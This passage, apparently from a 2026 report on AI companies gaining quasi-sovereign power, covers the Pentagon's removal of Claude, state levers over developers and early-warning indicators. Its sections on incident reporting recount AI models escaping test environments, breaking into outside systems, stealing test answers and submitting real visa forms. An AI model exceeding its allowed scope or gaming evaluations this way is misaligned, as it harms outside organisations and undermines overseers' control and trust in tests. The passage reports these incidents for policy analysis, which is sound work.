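The Pentagon found it hard to stop using Claude after banning it. Within days of Trump's order, American forces were reportedly using Claude in the war with Iran. The model was part of Maven, a system built by the software company Palantir that helped the forces find and rank targets, according to McNamee. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September.

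The Pentagon missed the deadline for removing Claude. On 10 September its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of that report, says the work overran because so many systems contained the model. The removal took a little over seven months from Trump's order.

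Scientific American reports that engineers have to take the old model out of each system separately, on top of the security reviews and retraining that any new model requires.

A hostile separation would probably take longer than seven months. Anthropic never cut the Pentagon off, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the move. If a company withdrew its model in the first week of a war, the armed forces would have to fight without it or use an unapproved substitute.

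The Pentagon kept Anthropic's model during the changeover and then got suppliers that accepted the Pentagon's terms, so the delay alone did not give Anthropic a veto over military policy. By Dahl's measure, Anthropic's refusal gave it little power over what the military would eventually do with AI, but it may have influenced what the military did with its main classified model in the meantime.

The government had limited power over Anthropic too. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, and by the third quarter of 2026 the company was taking in nearly that much every day, so losing the government as a customer would not have done much damage. The ban on contractors threatened far more, and Anthropic gave the court evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. But the California court had limited the ban by April,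 so nobody knows how much harm the full ban would have done.

The dispute did make the Pentagon less dependent on a single supplier. Michael told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake whatever happened with Anthropic, because the leading company can change from month to month, or even week to week. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported in August that staff could choose between three companies' models on the general AI service. If the military also approves several models for classified work, its next change of supplier should be quicker.

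### The June order

The June order against foreign use of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 took effect much faster, because the government only had to make one company stop and did not have to replace anything. Anthropic obeyed, suspending both models for everyone.

The order therefore did the US government little direct harm, but American organisations that had been using the models to find flaws in their software lost access along with everyone else. The suspension also gave allies such as Canada a reason to develop their own models, and if they succeed, American orders will affect them less.

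The government held this control only briefly, and by October Anthropic was again setting the conditions of access. An official can forbid a release in a day, but deciding every week which hospitals and banks should get a model requires staff who understand both the model and the customers.

### Ant Group

Six years earlier, China had shown how quickly a state could act against a technology company. Ant Group, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, ran Alipay, a payment app with about a billion users, and arranged loans through it. Ant planned to sell shares on 5 November 2020 at a valuation of more than $300 billion, in what would have been the largest share sale up to then. On 24 October its founder, Jack Ma, gave a speech accusing China's regulators of stifling innovation.

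Officials summoned Ma on 2 November and published stricter draft rules for online lending the same day. The Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale on 3 November, ten days after the speech. In April 2021 Ant agreed to become a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision, and in January 2023 Ma gave up control. That July Ant offered to buy back shares at a price that valued the company at about $79 billion, roughly a quarter of the valuation planned for the sale.

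Regulators also had reasons other than the speech. Banks and other investors had put up nearly all the money for the loans, so they would have taken most of the losses if borrowers defaulted. But the speech affected at least the timing, and no Chinese court was likely to ask whether officials were punishing a critic.

The state stopped the share sale and ended the founder's control without interrupting Alipay payments, which is a large part of why it could move so fast. But its actions made investors wary of Chinese technology companies. In February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Ma and other entrepreneurs to a public meeting meant to restore their confidence.

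Anthropic also wanted to sell shares after a quarrel with its government, but its sale, unlike Ant's, went ahead. The Securities and Exchange Commission cleared the paperwork nine months after Trump denounced the company. American officials have most of the powers that Chinese officials used against Ant, but those powers are spread among agencies and courts that do not always agree.

### What each tool costs

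Governments can do more than drop a supplier or restrict exports. The speeds and costs below are rough estimates for a large state with a frontier developer on its own soil.

| Tool | Likely speed | What the government gains | Main cost to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a supplier | Months | Freedom from the supplier's terms | Retraining, new security reviews, fewer bidders |
| Export control | Days | A say over foreign customers | Allies look for other suppliers |
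| Compulsory order | Days, longer if the company sues | Continued supply | Litigation and unwilling engineers |
| Antitrust case | Years | More competitors | Little effect until the case ends |
| Equity stake | Weeks to months | Income, perhaps a veto | Money, and a share in the company's profits |
| Nationalisation | Months, probably with new legislation | Ownership of models and chips | Compensation and lost staff |

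Using these tools can also make a government a less attractive customer. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body, calls the appeals ruling troubling and warns of more uncertainty for contractors. Firms that fear being labelled a security risk over a contract dispute may charge more or stay away from military work.

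A compulsory order would have worked fairly well for the Pentagon's original demand, because the two restrictions were only clauses in a contract. It would work less well if the government wanted a new model without certain safeguards, because engineers would have to build it and could resign. Nobody has tested in court whether the government can use the Defense Production Act to force a developer to retrain a model.

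Antitrust law is much slower. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and won in August 2024. In September 2025 the judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. ChatGPT did not exist when the case began. If a court did break up an AI developer, both halves could keep the best model, since copying it costs almost nothing, but they would have to divide the chips and the researchers.

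The control a government gets from an equity stake depends on the rights attached to the shares, not just on how much they are worth. In August 2025 the United States took almost 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, but it did not ask for a board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. Two months earlier, it had obtained a "golden share" in US Steel as a condition of letting a Japanese company buy the steelmaker. That share lets the president veto decisions such as moving production abroad. Altman's proposal to give the government 5% of OpenAI resembles the Intel deal, and it would not restrain the company unless the shares came with special rights.

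The US government could not buy control of Anthropic on the stock market, because the founders hold a majority of the votes on most matters. It would need their consent or a law that let it take the company over. The Constitution requires fair compensation for property the state takes, which at early December's share price would be about $2.2 trillion, or roughly five months of federal revenue.

American presidents have taken over private industry before. Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways in December 1917 under a wartime law, and the government ran them until March 1920 while paying the owners a guaranteed income. Harry Truman seized the steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court made him return them within two months because Congress had not authorised the seizure. A railway kept most of its value under new managers, but an AI developer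 might lose much of its value if its researchers left for a rival or another country, and the government could not lawfully force them to stay.

The government can therefore stop an AI company from doing something far more easily than it can take over the company's work. No American developer has quasi-sovereign power over the US government today under the third test in the working definition, because the government could prevent a release, ban a sale or drop the supplier, and has already shown it will accept the consequences. That would be less certain if a company quickly gained a capability lead and the government could not do without its model.

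### Strengthening and weakening each other

Singh and Reuel (2025) argue in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* that companies and states often strengthen each other. They sort events by whether the state or a company acted, and by whether the action strengthened or weakened the other.

| Who acted, and the effect | Singh and Reuel's example | An example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State strengthens companies | US deregulation and support for the Stargate data centres | The White House endorses the industry's September accord |
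| State weakens a company | The EU's digital laws, with heavy fines | The June order against Anthropic's models |
| Company strengthens a state | DeepSeek's models in Chinese government services | Claude helps American forces analyse intelligence |
| Company weakens a state | Russian propagandists use Meta's platforms to interfere in US elections | SpaceX slows the civilian Starlink service in Ukraine |

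The framework helps show that one relationship can move between categories. Claude strengthened the US armed forces by sorting intelligence faster than analysts could, and did it so well that the Pentagon came to depend on it. Singh and Reuel acknowledge that a company's help can create dependence later, and that their framework does not capture such delayed effects. It also leaves aside whether a company meant to weaken the state; Meta, for example, did not set out to help Russia. The four categories are useful for sorting events, but they don't measure how much power anyone gained, so they can't show whether companies or governments are gaining the upper hand.

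### If the state absorbs the companies' power

Many people expect governments to prevail over AI companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would set up its own project to build superhuman AI, because no private company could be trusted to handle it. On this view, the more powerful a developer became, the sooner the government would take it over.

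The events of 2026 fit this forecast better than one in which a company overpowers its government. Officials won the June contest within a day. They also found a way to absorb some of a developer's power without buying the company. In January Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language in every AI contract. If the appeals ruling stands, a supplier that refuses this language may lose far more than the contract. The government could then use private companies' models much as if it owned them, while investors kept paying for the chips.

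But there is also evidence against the forecast. The administration could not agree on an AI regulator in July and left the industry to write its own rules. The government also depends on the companies for people who can build and test frontier models. Even if officials gained legal control of a laboratory, they might still have to accept its engineers' word on what was possible. And while the government called Anthropic a security risk, it was also discussing how to use the company's newest model.

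If the state did absorb the companies' power, it would be much more accountable to the public than a private company with a very powerful model. Voters can dismiss a president, but they have no say over the seven founders who hold Anthropic's controlling share. Congress can cut off a programme's funding, and judges can order officials to explain themselves, as Judge Lin did.

However, a government can still restrain a company that abuses its power, but a government that abuses its own power answers only to its courts, legislature and voters. A government also already has an army, a police force and the power to tax. If AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an unlawful order, a president could remove one of the last practical limits on those powers. An aspiring autocrat would especially want AI for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that kill without a human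 decision, the two uses that Anthropic refused.

A company's refusal is a poor substitute for a law against such uses, because nobody elected Amodei and the Pentagon had other suppliers. But the refusal forced the government to make its demand openly, and two courts then examined it. If the Pentagon had owned the laboratory, the same argument might have taken place in a classified meeting.

State control would be less dangerous than company control if Congress limited how the government could use the models, courts could enforce those limits, and people outside the president's chain of command could see what the models were doing. Without those conditions, it could easily be worse, since fewer people would control more force. The difference might be small for people in other countries, as it was for Indians when the Crown took over from the East India Company.

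## What makes a signal an early warning

In June 2026 the US government could still override a frontier developer within a day. If that ability began to fade, people would need to notice before it was gone. An indicator is something observable whose change alters the probability that a company is gaining quasi-sovereign power. A leading indicator changes before the company has the power, and a lagging one changes afterwards. Intelligence analysts and economists have spent decades on similar problems, and many of their methods would work for AI companies. But economists have dozens of financial crises to learn from, while there have been very few company-states to study.

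### Common if true, rare if not

Pherson Associates' *Indicators* (2012), a set of training slides for law-enforcement analysts, defines an indicator as a set of conditions that would be very unlikely to occur together unless the suspected thing were happening. For example, the signs of an illegal drug laboratory include covered windows, exhaust fans running in cold weather, high electricity bills and acetone bought in multi-gallon lots. Many innocent households have one of these, but hardly any have all four.

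*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles first written for CIA analysts. The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* compares weak evidence to a fever, from which a doctor can learn that a patient is ill but little about which illness it is. Heuer recommends listing the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then judging how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. Evidence that fits all the explanations equally well is useless for choosing between them.

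An AI company that is growing in importance might simply be a successful business, might be carrying out its government's policy, or might be gaining power that no government can readily take back. Doubled revenue and new bodyguards for the chief executive fit all three explanations. If the company openly defied its home government for months without punishment, that would fit only the third well. Heuer also advises trying to disprove each explanation instead of collecting support for a favourite, because many facts fit almost any reasonable theory.

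### Time to act

A signal is early only if it leaves time for a response. Suppose a warning sign appears twelve months before a company becomes too costly to restrain. If the figures come out six months late and the government needs seven months to act, then

12 − 6 − 7 = −1

and the government finishes a month too late. The same sign would be useful to a government that could act in three months.

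Signals can also come too early. Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann (2018), in *Early warning indicators of banking crises*, look for signals that appear within three years of a crisis and stay on as it approaches. A signal based on house prices may not stay on, because prices tend to rise quickly during a boom and then slow or fall shortly before the crash. An official who sees them slowing cannot tell whether the danger has passed or is about to arrive.

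A fall in lobbying spending is ambiguous in the same way. Pherson Associates' slides similarly list a fall in reports of gang violence as one sign that a single gang dominates an area, because the gang has no rivals left to fight.

### Disguise

Pherson Associates warn, "Targets learn your indicators and adapt". For example, if a regulator investigates every company that supplies more than 20% of a ministry's computing, a company can stop at 19% and supply the rest through a partner. Heuer suggests noting beside each piece of evidence how easily someone could hide or fake it, and who would have a reason to. Records kept by someone other than the target, like Morel's shipping books or the tear gas makers' invoices, are usually the safest evidence.

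When an expected sign is missing, Heuer asks why. The event may not have happened, it may have happened where nobody could normally see it, someone may be concealing it, or nobody may have looked. The last two possibilities matter a great deal with AI companies, because they do much of the work with their best models on their own computers. A well-planned deception would leave little evidence, so an analyst cannot rule one out just because there is no sign of it.

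### What one signal is worth

Suppose that 2% of the companies in some group are gaining quasi-sovereign power. A certain signal appears in 80% of those companies and in 10% of the others. If an analyst sees the signal in one company, the probability that it is gaining the power is

(0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 0.14

or about 14%. This surprises many people, because the signal sounds reliable. Out of 1,000 companies, 20 are gaining the power and 16 of them show the signal. But 98 of the 980 harmless companies show it too, so most of the alarms are false.

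A second signal with the same error rates raises the probability to about 57% if the two are independent, meaning that a harmless company that shows the first signal is no more likely than any other harmless company to show the second. On average, 12.8 of the 16 dangerous companies and 9.8 of the 98 harmless ones would show both signals.

Real signals often have a common cause. A fast-growing company buys more chips and contracts for more electricity, whether or not it is gaining power over a government. Suppose that, among companies with the first signal, 70% of the harmless ones and 90% of the dangerous ones also show the second. Seeing the second signal then raises the probability that a company is dangerous only from 14% to about 17%. An analyst might learn little more from ten signals that all follow from a company's size than from one of them.

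Concealment makes both the presence and the absence of a signal less informative. If dangerous companies hide the signal half the time, only 40% of them show it, and seeing it raises the probability that a company is dangerous from 2% to 7.5% instead of 14%. Not seeing it lowers the probability to 1.3% instead of about 0.5%.

The results also depend heavily on the starting probability of 2%, which is invented. If it were 20%, a single signal would raise the probability to 67%. Nobody has a well-founded starting probability for AI companies, so these calculations are better for comparing signals than for estimating the danger.

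A 14% probability can still justify a response. One that would fully prevent the harm is worth making if its expense and side effects amount to less than 14% of that harm. An audit could easily meet this test when nationalisation would not. A sensible government would therefore investigate more closely after a first alarm, and take drastic measures only if several independent signals agreed.

### Choosing a threshold

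Most indicators are quantities, so someone has to choose the value at which each one counts as a warning. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, in *Leading indicators of currency crises*, treat an unusual value as a warning that a crisis may follow within 24 months. They set each indicator's threshold to balance the risk of false alarms against the risk of missing crises.

In an example from British banking, Aldasoro and colleagues measure how far the ratio of private debt to GDP has risen above its long-run trend. A threshold of 9 percentage points gave warning in the three years before each of Britain's two crises, in 1991 and 2007, but it also gave some false alarms. A threshold above 11.5 would have missed the 2007 crisis, and one below 9 would only have added false alarms.

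Ideally, the choice of threshold would reflect how much worse a missed crisis is than a false alarm, but Aldasoro and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure this precisely. Instead, they consider only thresholds that catch at least two-thirds of crises, and pick the one with the fewest false alarms per correct warning. They can count both kinds of error because, for most indicators, they have data from many countries, often going back to 1980.

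Even with so much data, the record is mixed. Edison extended Kaminsky and colleagues' system in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* and found that it did fairly well at anticipating some of the crises of 1997 and 1998. According to *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises*, the system also gave many false alarms and could not predict exactly when a crisis would come. A warning system for AI companies would start with far fewer cases and would probably do worse.

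### The AI Power Disparity Index

*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed proposal for measuring power in AI. It builds on Dahl's idea that power is always a relation between two parties, so a company's power must be assessed separately for each ministry, university or group of people it has power over. For each pair, A and B, the index would record the bases, means and scope of A's power, as Dahl did. It would also record the degree of that power, which Dahl defined as how much A changes the probability that B does something, and the costs of the influence to A and B.

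The second government in the pension example shows how this would work. The base of the company's power is a system that the government cannot replace for a year, the means is a threat to leave, and the scope is the government's tax policy. The degree is 0.7, as in the original example. If the company left, it would lose the contract, and pensions would go unpaid for a year.

Kim and colleagues describe both what B loses by complying and what B loses by refusing. The loss from refusing matters much more for revocability. If B would lose little by accepting a company's demand but would be ruined by rejecting it, an index that recorded only the loss from accepting would make the company look weak.

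The proposed index starts with four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. Each can have power over the other three, which makes twelve relationships to assess. If the index listed ten technology companies separately instead of the sector, there would be 156. Such detail would be expensive, but an index that treated the sector as one group could not show that a single company was becoming more powerful than the others.

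Kim and colleagues recommend choosing the measures by the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again until their views settle. Anonymity is especially useful here because the experts would have power over one another. An academic whose laboratory depends on a company's money might hesitate to contradict that company's representative in a meeting.

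The paper provides a framework for an index but no scores. Kim and colleagues deal mainly with what the index should measure, which is the first of ten steps in a standard handbook on building indexes. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a working version.

Anyone who builds it will have to decide whether to publish a single score. A company that scored 10 for infrastructure and 0 for six other powers would average 1.4, while a company that scored 2 for everything would average 2. The average makes the second company look more powerful, even though only the first might be able to stop a government from working. Kim and colleagues recognise this danger and would publish a profile for each party alongside the assessments of each pair. The highest score in the profile is more useful than the average for spotting quasi-sovereign power, since a company needs only one public function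 to qualify.

*Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) presents a related index, with pilot scores for some AI providers on participatory governance, inclusivity and diversity, transparency, and accountability. These scores could help show whether outsiders would learn of a problem, but they do not measure power, since a company could score well on all four and still be impossible for a ministry to replace.

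### What 272 experts expected

Researchers have already used the Delphi method to ask about concentrated power in AI. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts considered 24 risks over the following five years. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

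| Rating of power centralisation | Result |
|---|---|
| Average severity, from 1 to 5 | 3.47 |
| Chance of catastrophic harm if current practices continue | 18.0% |
| Chance of catastrophic harm with practical, cost-effective safeguards | 11% |
| Experts who named it among their three greatest concerns | 23.5% |

Power centralisation had the fourth-highest severity, but the three risks above it all scored 3.49, so the ranking means little. It came second among the experts' greatest concerns, after weapons and cyberattacks. The 18% figure has a 95% confidence interval of 12.1% to 24.8%.

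These numbers do not give the probability that a company will gain quasi-sovereign power, because Saeri and colleagues defined the risk more broadly, as AI concentrating power and resources in certain groups, leading to unfair distribution of benefits and greater inequality. Those groups could include a government. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or permanent authoritarian rule. One expert explained a severity rating by describing large companies driving start-ups out of the market, which is very different from exercising the powers of a state.

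Only 80 of the experts claimed expertise in power centralisation. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The survey also predates the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the other events of 2026. It is good evidence that many specialists take the subject seriously, but the 18% should not replace the invented 2% in the earlier calculation. Starting from 18%, a single signal would raise the probability to 64%, and almost any growing company would look dangerous.

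### Candidate signals

*Signals in the Noise* (2026) looks for public evidence of a different danger, AI systems escaping human control, but many of the same records would help detect developers gaining quasi-sovereign power. These include government procurement databases, company filings and job advertisements. The paper argues that plenty of data exists but nobody is searching it for changes caused by AI. It also acknowledges that some of the most telling evidence is available only to people with privileged access.

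The table lists one or two signals for each power. Its thresholds are proposals, and no body of past cases supports the exact numbers.

| Power | Signal | Data source | Proposed threshold | Likeliest false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | More armed guards or weapons than the company's sites need | Sellers' records and guard licences | Twice as many per site as at similar companies | A real threat to staff |
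| Force | The company's models attack outside networks | The company's logs | One deliberate attack | An accident during a security test |
| Diplomacy | The company defies its home government's policy abroad | Export records and foreign contracts | 90 days without a serious penalty | Officials privately agreed to it |
| Infrastructure | Essential government work stops when one supplier's model is off | Unannounced switch-off tests | A fifth of the work still stopped after a week | A badly planned test |
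| Rules | Chip sellers, cloud companies or insurers demand a private safety certificate | Contracts and insurance policies | Suppliers with half the market demand it, and no public body hears appeals | A harmless standard that developers already meet |
| Capture | An agency sides with a company against its own experts | Decision records and drafts | Three times in two years | The experts were wrong |
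| Capability lead | The company's best internal system is far ahead of its rivals' best | Evaluators with inside access | Twelve months of progress at the 2025 pace | A rival is about to catch up |
| Revocability | Replacing the company takes too long | Timed changes of supplier | Six months | Slow paperwork |
| Revocability | Officials who could do the work leave | Payrolls and vacancies | Half of them in two years | They moved to another agency |

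A low threshold makes sense where the harm could be serious and investigators can quickly check the innocent explanation. One deliberate attack on an outside network is therefore enough to count as a warning, because investigators should be able to tell from the logs who ordered it. The threshold for regulatory capture is higher because agencies sometimes have good reasons to overrule their experts, so a single decision would prove very little.

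Each public function needs its own time limit for replacing a supplier, based on how long people can manage without the service. A six-month limit may be too strict. The Pentagon's seven-month removal of Claude would have triggered a warning, even though the delay gave Anthropic no veto over military policy. But six months would be far too long to leave a pension payment system without a replacement.

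Several of these signals would tend to appear together. If the officials who know how to run a pension system leave, replacing its supplier will take longer, and more work will stop in a switch-off test. Counting these as three independent warnings would be a mistake, just like counting chip purchases and electricity contracts separately. An agency's repeated decisions against its experts' advice and a model's attacks on outside networks have less in common, so seeing both would be much stronger evidence.

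The signal for diplomacy may be the hardest to explain away, but it is likely to come late, because a company would be foolish to defy its home government for 90 days unless it already had reason to think it would go unpunished.

### Three past companies

As a rough test of the list, the next table shows whether each signal, or its nearest equivalent at the time, was present before three historical events: the East India Company's conquest of Bengal in 1757, the British South Africa Company's raid on the Transvaal in December 1895, and the collapse of Insull's Middle West Utilities in 1932. The table omits capability lead, which has no close historical equivalent.

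| Signal | East India Company | British South Africa Company | Middle West Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Yes | Yes | No |
| Diplomacy | No | No | No |
| Infrastructure | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rules | Partly | Partly | No |
| Capture | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Revocability | Yes | Yes | No |

Armed force works fairly well as an early warning. About 3,000 soldiers fought for the East India Company at Plassey, far more than it usually had in India before 1750, and the British South Africa Company had more police on the border than it needed to guard a railway. But both companies had an innocent explanation, since the East India Company was competing with the French and the British South Africa Company did plan a railway. The table therefore rates this signal higher than a cautious official at the time might have.

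Diplomacy failed in all three cases. The East India Company's directors did not openly deny the public's claim to Bengal's revenue until 1767, ten years after the conquest, and Jameson had already crossed the border when he ignored the order to turn back. This supports the suspicion that open defiance is a lagging signal.

Middle West met only one of the warning signs on the list, because its local utilities supplied towns that had no other source of electricity. It controlled those utilities through layers of holding companies, which nothing on the list would detect. By the list's criteria it was also easy to restrain, although regulators needed years to work out who controlled what. A table of ownership and voting rights would have given earlier warning than anything about guards or treaties.

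Scoring the signals this way makes them look better than they are, because the cases are famous for what happened next. Anyone who has read about the Jameson Raid knows that the police on the border mattered, but an official reading reports in 1895 would have had to pick them out from many other movements of men and supplies. The choice of signals has the same bias, since the histories of these companies helped suggest what to look for.

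Three cases are also too few to measure accuracy. If a signal appeared in two of them, the 95% confidence interval for how often it appears in similar cases is 9% to 99%. Worse, the test includes no companies that stayed harmless, so it can't measure false alarms. Even a feature that most companies share, such as having a head office, would appear in all three cases.

The Hudson's Bay Company shows why harmless cases matter. It would probably have triggered the revocability signal for much of its history, because Britain had nobody else ready to run its territory in North America. Yet it never conquered anything like Bengal. If most chartered companies were equally hard to replace, that trait would have been poor evidence of danger, even though both chartered companies in the table had it.

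A fairer test would start with every company that received a charter in a given period, including the failures. Researchers who did not know each company's fate would record its soldiers, courts and contracts at a fixed date, then count how many alarms were right. The equivalent for AI is to set the thresholds now, measure every frontier developer the same way each year, and publish the false alarms.

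## Who could observe the signals, and how late

A threshold is useful only if somebody can tell when it has been crossed. Morel could infer forced labour from shipping records because his job let him see the cargo going in both directions. Nobody outside a frontier developer can see its work that completely, but several groups can see parts of it.

### What each observer can see

Investors in a listed company see the most about its money and ownership. American securities law requires accounts every quarter and notice of certain major events within days. Anthropic's filings show that its seven founders can outvote every other shareholder on most matters. Regulators took years to establish this kind of fact about Insull's companies. The filings contain much less about what the models do. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that risk factors fill about 80 of the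 prospectus's 261 pages. But lawyers write risk factors partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so they list remote dangers along with pressing ones. If a ministry could no longer replace a company, the only sign in that company's filings might be a high rate of contract renewals. OpenAI does not have to file any of this while it stays private.

Regulators can demand documents, but mostly within their own field. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can investigate whether a company misled investors, but no federal agency has a general right to inspect an unreleased model. The Commerce Department's testing centre needs the developers' consent. The think tank IFP put the centre's operating budget at $15 million a year and estimated that it needed at least $84 million for the work the government had already assigned it. Officials do sometimes learn about a model before the public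 does. OECD's *US Government Restricts Release of Advanced AI Models Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) records that the US government coordinated a controlled rollout of new models in June. But officials might not learn about a model that a company never asked to release.

Governments can see their own dependence far more clearly. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, can require federal agencies to hand over staffing records and contracts without asking any AI company. It could therefore check how long a change of supplier takes and whether officials who could do the work are leaving, which are the two revocability signals in the earlier table.

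Outside auditors see what their contracts allow, and under the September accord they report to a committee of the company's own board. Preparing records for them can still uncover incidents. In August 2026, before METR had looked at anything, Anthropic was gathering test records to share with it and found some that an earlier search had missed. One of them showed an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaking into a real computer system in January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

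Employees have the best view, because they know which models the company uses internally and what for. They may not be able to do much about what they see. According to a New York Times report that Görgen cites, the OpenAI staff who raised concerns before the Hugging Face break-in were told that testing had to keep to the release schedule. A company can also restrict a sensitive project to a few people, so most employees know little more than outsiders do.

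Journalists have no right to a company's records, but they can sometimes get the government's copies. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) drew on emails and texts that revealed delays in Canberra. Independent researchers can also look for traces that models leave online. The laboratory Transluce found that OpenAI's agents had accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the SEC, which OpenAI had not noticed.

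Rival developers can judge a competitor's released models well, and they learn more by hiring its staff. Some also share safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes this continuous sharing from incident reporting, which means formally notifying a public authority. Rivals have no right to examine an unreleased model, and they gain if the public thinks a competitor is dangerous. Chip and cloud suppliers may be more reliable sources because their invoices show how much computing a developer buys, though not how the developer uses it.

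Foreign governments can test models if the developer agrees. Britain's AI Security Institute ran Claude Mythos 5 without its usual safeguards and with internet access. On 4 August it reported that the model had gone beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). Few countries have an institute that could do this. Australia learned what an OpenAI model could do because the model had broken into an Australian government system.

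### What the law requires

Several laws now require developers to report some incidents, but they say little about models that stay inside the company.

| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline | Models used only internally |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, to the state's emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Large developers send summaries of catastrophic risk, normally every three months |
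| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same kinds of incident, to the state | 72 hours | Much the same as California |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office and national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Largely outside the rules if the company never puts the model on the EU market |
| US securities law, for listed companies | Information that matters to investors | Four business days after finding that a breach of the company's own systems is material | No specific duty |

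The EU code is voluntary, but companies that sign it use it to show they are obeying the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Under the code, outside evaluators should test the riskiest models, with some exceptions.

Even a major accident can fall outside the American state reporting laws. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. The models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report this. California, New York and Illinois use the same four categories of critical safety incident. Three of the categories require actual harm, such as injury or death. The other requires that a model deceived its developer to get around controls, did so outside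 a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and thereby showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

All of those conditions are hard to establish without an investigation, yet a company has to judge them before it knows whether it must report. Arnold and Llerena would instead require companies to report any event likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risks. They also point out that a report needs to contain little more than a date and a short summary, and that some states restrict officials from sharing what companies tell them about internal use.

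The laws are even less suited to quasi-sovereign power. California defines a catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage. A company could make itself irreplaceable to a pension ministry, or build a twelve-month capability lead, without hurting anyone.

Whistleblower law has similar gaps. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company, but not if they tell a newspaper. A salesperson who noticed that a ministry could no longer cancel its contract would not be in the protected group and would probably have no crime to report. Federal law protects people who tell the SEC about securities violations, and the SEC can pay them 10% to 30% of the penalties in large cases. Since August 2026, EU law has also protected workers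 who report breaches of the AI Act.

### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's official term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force with three other officials, including Emil Michael of the Pentagon. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reported that the force has no statutory authority.

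The Force's first case came within days. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice visa application, but when the practice form failed to load, the model found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of them. Anthropic told the government, and on 9 October the Force declared that all AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. The statement did not say what would happen to a company that failed to comply (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

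The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days (until 12 February 2027) to decide how the government should handle the technology. It put Michael in charge of building a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and other problems. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

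Michael is an awkward choice, since he is the Pentagon's technology chief and the Pentagon is still fighting Anthropic in court. Hoefer points out that a regulator or plaintiff can learn from a candid report exactly what a company knew and when. Companies would have even more reason to be guarded if their reports went to an official whose department had called one of them a security risk. American aviation deals with this problem by having pilots report near-accidents to NASA, which does not regulate them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which studied nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, treats whether reports go to a regulator as one of the main design decisions.

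On 16 October three federal bodies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The agencies ask developers to preserve evidence, report incidents to the government and share information about near-misses. On 6 November the Justice Department launched a separate task force to stop "bad actors at home or abroad" from manipulating the technology (Bonk, 2026, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*). By early December the Force did not appear to have announced that its own reporting system was running.

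### How late the reports came

The incidents of 2026 give a rough idea of how long outsiders had to wait.

| Incident | When it happened | Who found it, and when | When the developer told those affected or the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude breaks into an outside system during a test | January | Anthropic, in August | By 9 September |
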